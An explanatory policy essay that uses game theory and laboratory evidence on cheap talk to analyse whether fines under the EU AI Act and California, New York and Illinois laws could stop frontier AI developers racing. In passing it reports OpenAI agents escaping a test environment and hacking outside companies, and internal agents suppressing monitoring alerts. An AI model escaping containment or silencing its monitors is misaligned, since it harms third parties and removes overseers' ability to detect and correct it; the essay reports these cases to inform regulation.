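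Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has doubted that an industry-wide slowdown is needed. If he prefers that everyone keep going, his position fits a deadlock. He may instead think that each company has enough reason to be careful on its own, in which case caution is the dominant strategy. Telling companies that their rivals will slow down would achieve little in either case. But Meta's chief scientist signed the July petition, so even one company's view of the game may not be settled.

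Governments are also players, and some seem to see a prize for winning. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. A government that values winning this much may prefer to race even if its rival holds back, and one that sees the proposal as a trick has no reason to expect others to hold back. Even if American developers were all willing to slow down together, the American and Chinese governments could still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

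### Why a promise to cooperate may say little

All these public statements share a problem that the game theorist Robert Aumann identified in 1990. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) explains it with Aumann's payoffs. Two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 8. This is a stag hunt with a belief threshold of 7/8.

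A player who intends to defect gets 8 if the other cooperates and 7 otherwise, so she also wants the other to cooperate. She therefore has as much reason to promise cooperation as a player who means it. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate gives no information about what the players will do.

The objection doesn't apply to every stag hunt. If a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a hunter who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by misleading the other. But an AI developer that plans to race would usually like its rivals to slow down, so it could say "I will if you will" without meaning it, as could a developer in a prisoner's dilemma.

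The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but doubted that people would behave as he predicted. A player who expects her promise to be believed expects the other player to cooperate, and in a stag hunt her best choice is then to keep the promise. Farrell had also suggested that much depends on whether a player decides what to do before or after speaking.

Charness tested both ideas with 252 people in Barcelona. In each pair, one player could send the other a written message saying what he or she intended to choose. Some senders wrote the message before choosing. Others had to choose first, and their receivers knew this.

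| Game and order | Messages promising cooperation | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt, no message** | | 16% |
| **Stag hunt, message before choice** | 95% | 86% |
| **Stag hunt, choice before message** | 82% | 38% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice** | 79% | 2% |

Messages worked very well when players sent them before choosing, even in a version with a threshold of 7/8, so Aumann's conclusion was too strong as a prediction of behaviour. When senders had already chosen, the results varied widely between groups. One group kept every promise, while another kept only about 7 per cent. Under the most conservative test, this treatment did not differ significantly from having no messages.

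In the prisoner's dilemma, players made the same promise almost as often, but about nine in ten of those who made it then defected. So an observer who heard only the promises would have struggled to tell which game they were playing, though their later choices made it obvious.

Promises may also be less effective when everyone makes them. Charness describes an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages. Players promised to cooperate 81 per cent of the time but cooperated only 42 per cent of the time, compared with a cooperation rate of 19 per cent without messages. When Charness used the same payoffs with only one sender, players cooperated 90 per cent of the time. The two experiments differed in other ways, including where they took place and whether people wrote by hand, so the number of senders may not fully explain the gap.

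AI developers resemble the players who chose before sending their message, because a company that calls for a slowdown may already have hired the staff and bought the chips for its next model. Several developers are also speaking at once, to governments and investors as well as to each other. Aumann's objection is therefore probably stronger here than in Charness's most successful treatment.

A developer can make its promise more informative by letting others check it. Anthropic's policy calls for strong evidence that competitors have good safeguards, and a public statement alone would presumably not count. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that evidence. They have started work at Anthropic, so it has kept one promise, though one that was easier to keep than a promise to slow down would be.

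### Pauses made alone

Pauses are better evidence than promises because the developer gives something up. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic has also paused some of its work without waiting for its rivals.

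A developer that pauses while its rivals continue isn't behaving as the simplest prisoner's dilemma predicts. But a pause after an accident may mostly protect the company itself, since another escape could bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. A short pause to fix the problem may be worth it whatever rivals do, which would make caution the dominant strategy and coordination unnecessary.

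These pauses therefore don't show that either company would accept a long slowdown to reduce a risk that falls mostly on other people. A developer might lose a small part of its lead by pausing for two weeks, but it could lose all of it by pausing for a year. Caution could therefore be the developer's dominant strategy when it considers a short pause, even if it would face a prisoner's dilemma over a long one.

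Rivals' reactions would be better evidence than the pauses themselves of which game the companies are in. If rivals slowed down when one company did, that would suggest a stag hunt, unless the accident had frightened them too. If they sped up to exploit the opening, a prisoner's dilemma or Hawk/Dove would be more likely. An outsider would need to see how fast they were training new models, because a company can delay a release while continuing its research at full speed.

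## What current penalties could do to developers' choices

We can work out what a given penalty would do in a coordination game and in a prisoner's dilemma without knowing which one developers are in. The penalties available in December 2026 differ greatly in size. The European Commission can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of euros. California and New York can seek at most a few million dollars for a single violation, and the White House accord of September 2026 has no legal penalty.

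| Instrument | Developers covered | Conduct penalised | Maximum fine | Means of detection | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 101** | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Breaking the Act's rules, misleading the Commission, refusing it access | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission demands for documents and access to models | August 2026 |
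| **California, SB 53** | Large frontier developers | Failing to publish documents, report incidents or follow one's own framework | $1 million per violation | Developers' reports, whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers | Largely the same failures | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Developers' filings, a new state office | January 2027 |
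| **Illinois, SB 315** | Large frontier developers | Failures over frameworks, incident reports and audits | Higher for repeat violations | Developers' reports, yearly outside audits | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| **White House accord** | Companies that signed | Nothing | None | No legal enforcement | Never |

### What brings a fine

The European Commission says the EU's rules apply to any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose AI model (such as the model behind a chatbot) on the EU market. The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum fine applies to breaking the rules and to giving the Commission misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the 3 per cent cap remains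 in the European Commission's *Article 101*, which includes those amendments.

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. A large developer can also be fined for not following its own framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). So a developer that skips a safety test may be breaking the law if its framework promised that test, but it has much less to fear if it didn't.

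New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut both by 90 per cent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also defined large developers by annual revenue above $500 million, as California does, instead of by computing power. The governor signed it in March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

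Illinois followed in July with the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). But the audits, and the requirement that large developers have a framework, don't start until 2028.

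### A developer that gains €300 million

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would gain €300 million by skipping a round of tests, perhaps by releasing its model a few weeks sooner. The full EU fine, 3 per cent of turnover, would be €600 million. The developer would be deterred only if the chance of paying that fine were at least 50 per cent, because below that the expected penalty is smaller than the gain.

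That threshold is high because the Commission would have to discover the breach, prove intent or negligence, and then decide to impose the maximum fine. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous one had, the overall chance would be about 51 per cent.

A €1 million fine can't deter this developer, because it would be €299 million better off even if it were certain to pay. The state caps apply to each violation, so several violations could cost more, but the developer would have to be certain of paying 300 such fines to cancel the gain.

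The EU cap depends on last year's turnover, whereas the gain from racing may lie in the future. The Commission could fine a young company with a turnover of €1 billion at most €30 million. If that company stood to gain €300 million by skipping the tests, the fine could not deter it. The cap is also low relative to current sales when a company is growing quickly. If turnover triples in a year, 3 per cent of last year's figure is only 1 per cent of this year's.

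### The same fine in two games

The penalty needed to change a developer's choice depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma where skipping the tests gains the developer €300 million whatever its main rival does, an expected penalty below that amount would not change its choice.

Now suppose the developer gains €300 million by skipping tests if its rival also skips them, but loses €100 million if the rival tests, because customers and courts then judge the developer more harshly. In the earlier notation, *l* is 300 and *g* is −100, so this is a stag hunt. The developer should test if it thinks its rival is at least 75 per cent likely to test.

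| Penalty for skipping | Expected penalty | Best choice in the dilemma | Belief threshold in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | Skip | 75% |
| **€1 million, certain** | €1 million | Skip | 74.75% |
| **€600 million, 10% chance** | €60 million | Skip | 60% |
| **€600 million, 25% chance** | €150 million | Skip | 37.5% |
| **€600 million, 60% chance** | €360 million | Test | 0% |

In the stag hunt, testing becomes risk dominant once the expected penalty passes €100 million. A one-in-six chance of the full EU fine is enough to reach that threshold, whereas deterring the same developer in the prisoner's dilemma takes a one-in-two chance. The Commission could therefore encourage testing even if it caught only a minority of offenders, as long as developers prefer to test when their rivals do.

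A fine of €1 million that is certain to be imposed lowers the threshold by a quarter of a percentage point. If a fine that small changed what developers did, it would almost certainly be by changing what they expected of each other or by leading them to see skipping tests as wrong. Bohnet and Cooter reported this kind of effect, but for small sums in a laboratory.

The EU fine might also turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. A flat penalty can't do that here, but the expected fine may depend on what rivals do, because the Commission has to show at least negligence and that may be easier when every other developer has run the tests. Suppose a developer that skips the tests has a 30 per cent chance of the full fine if its rival also skips them and a 60 per cent chance if its rival runs them. The expected penalties are then €180 million and €360 million. Skipping gains the developer €120 million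 in the first case and costs it €60 million in the second, which makes the game a stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3. Nobody knows yet whether the Commission will judge negligence this way.

California's and New York's fines would have almost no effect on what companies of this size choose in a prisoner's dilemma. The documents these laws require may matter more, because rivals can read what a developer has promised in its published framework, and its staff can compare its conduct with those promises. In a stag hunt, that could make developers more confident that others will keep their promises, though a $1 million fine makes a promise only slightly more credible.

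Illinois could do more once its audits begin. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law requires audit results to be published. In a stag hunt, published audits could show each developer that its rivals are complying, which it needs to know before it will comply itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, a bad audit would matter to a self-interested developer only if it led to heavy costs, such as lost customers or lawsuits.

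The White House accord can't change a self-interested developer's best choice in a prisoner's dilemma unless breaking it damages the company's reputation. In a stag hunt, it could work like the recommendations that players followed in the laboratory without any threat of a fine, but only if each company knew exactly what the others had agreed to do and believed they would do it.

### One standard that lasts

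If developers are in a stag hunt, the drafter must first point them all to the same outcome. Lawyers disagree about whether the American states have done so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues call them part of an emerging patchwork.

The three laws require similar documents but set no common safety standard, because each developer writes its own framework. One might promise to delay any model that fails a particular test, while another might promise only to consider the result. Both could obey the law without knowing what to expect of each other. Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less.

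A dispute in February 2026 shows that such a standard can be hard to apply. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. A rule that named the required tests would leave less room for argument, and New York's new office may be able to write one. But officials could choose the wrong tests, or the tests could go out of date and developers could keep running them because everyone else does.

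Developers also need to expect the standard to last. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a statement that would treat some of those laws as overridden (pre-empted) by federal law. Neither is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress still had not passed a comprehensive law by early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

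As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is most of what the three state laws do. One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, now wants it to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes and that she may go ahead without him.

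This uncertainty could weaken the state laws before anyone repeals them. Colorado replaced its own AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against it. With that example in mind, a developer may put off complying in New York or Illinois until it sees whether those laws last. If it expects its rivals to wait too, it has even less reason to comply first.

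### Publicity and visible compliance

A penalty is easier to publicise to large frontier developers than to a town's dog owners, because there are few such developers and all of them have lawyers who will read the law. But developers are much less likely to know how their rivals are responding to the penalty than to know that it exists.

California's official reports may not help developers much in judging their rivals. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but ZwillGen notes that the information will be anonymised and combined. Suppose the report covers twelve incidents, and a developer knows that two were its own. It can work out that its rivals had ten between them, but not which rivals had them or which companies followed their frameworks, and it may well conclude that the others are careless. The hard workers in Galbiati and colleagues'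 experiment made a similar mistake when they took a sanction as a sign that their partners had slacked.

A well-publicised penalty can also make developers doubt that others are being careful. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, a company spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singled OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair defence, but a careful rival might hear it and wonder whether any other lab had been careful.

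A drafter can reduce this risk by having auditors examine every developer on a fixed schedule and publishing all the named results together. If one company fails and five pass, the careful ones learn that they are in the majority. If most fail, publication will make things worse for a while, and the authority will need a penalty large enough to deter, because it can no longer rely on developers trusting each other. New York and Illinois fixed their starting dates well in advance, so developers have little reason to treat the start of enforcement as a sign of how a rival has behaved.

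Visible compliance also fails to reassure rivals if the part they can see is easy to do. Illinois's auditors will check whether developers comply with the law's framework requirements, according to Wilson Sonsini. A company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. Its rivals can read the framework, so a clean audit would do little to persuade them that the company was being careful. Developers also hire their own auditors, which gives rivals another reason for doubt.

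### Coverage of enough developers

A penalty can fail if it exempts too many of the companies that the others worry about. Suppose each of six developers would want to comply only if at least four of the other five did. If the law covers only four of them, and nobody expects the two exempt companies to comply, each covered developer can count on at most three others. None of them then wants to comply, though all six might have complied if the law had covered everyone. The fine would have to be large enough to make each of the four comply even when too few others do.

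The revenue threshold in California and New York could cause this problem. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell could fall outside the rules for large developers, even if it is near the front of the race. New York's earlier definition, based on computing power, was better suited to covering such a company. The FRONTIER Act would also use computing power and cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Such a threshold could still miss a rival that built an equally capable model with less computing power.

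EU rules apply to foreign companies, but only those that place a model on the EU market. A developer could choose not to sell in Europe, or use its most capable system internally for months before selling it. Illinois addresses part of this gap by requiring large developers to submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. A drafter mainly worried about racing would want that duty to apply well before release.

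Wide coverage also has a drawback. If the law includes many small companies that can't afford to comply, their violations will make the standard look widely ignored. It is probably better to cover every developer the leaders regard as a serious rival and leave out the rest.

### A larger fine or better detection

If developers are in a dilemma and care only about profit, the drafter has to raise the expected penalty above the gain from a violation. With a 10 per cent chance of the full fine, the EU's maximum has an expected cost of €60 million to the developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Doubling either the cap or the chance of the full fine would raise that to €120 million. To deter a violation worth €300 million, with the chance still at 10 per cent, the fine would have to exceed €3 billion, or 15 per cent of turnover.

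A larger fine and better detection are equivalent in the arithmetic, but better detection can also show developers whether their rivals are complying. A developer who would comply only if others did needs to know that. A larger fine doesn't provide this information, and it may make violations harder to see by giving developers more reason to hide them.

A duty to report incidents within 72 hours doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed them, and California's case against OpenAI shows how hard detection can be. The state sued after OpenAI's agents escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state notes that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI has also told the state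 that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Developers may also notice less of what their systems do as those systems improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, as California noted in its complaint. A fine for failing to report can encourage a company to monitor its systems more closely, but giving outside evaluators access to those systems would address the problem more directly.

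The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and heavily redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. Whether or not they are true, a drafter has to consider what a company gains by staying silent. Under SB 53, failing to report an incident costs at most $1 million per violation, while reporting it might lead to an expensive lawsuit. The EU handles this better, because fines for misleading the Commission have the same 3 per cent cap as fines for breaking the underlying rule.

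IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California based its two claims on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53, and that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. For eighty violations, the two companies named would owe $400,000 in total. The total could be far higher if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

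But besides fines, the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking back the profit can't deter a company by itself unless detection is certain. A developer that gained €300 million and had a 10 per cent chance of having to return it would still be €270 million ahead on average. But if the Commission could take back the gain as well as imposing its €600 million maximum fine, the developer would lose €900 million if caught, and the chance of being caught needed to deter it would fall from 50 to 33 per cent.

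A court order also guards against developers treating a fine as a price, as the Israeli parents seem to have done. New York charges $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. That is $365,000 a year, or about ten minutes' revenue for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If there were no other consequence, its managers might reasonably see the charge as a fee for keeping the documents private.

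Higher fines for repeat violations help a little, but New York's $3 million fine is trivial next to a gain of €300 million. A drafter who can't get a larger fine through the legislature could instead give the regulator power to stop a release until the developer has run the tests. The developer would then lose the few weeks' lead that made skipping the tests worthwhile.
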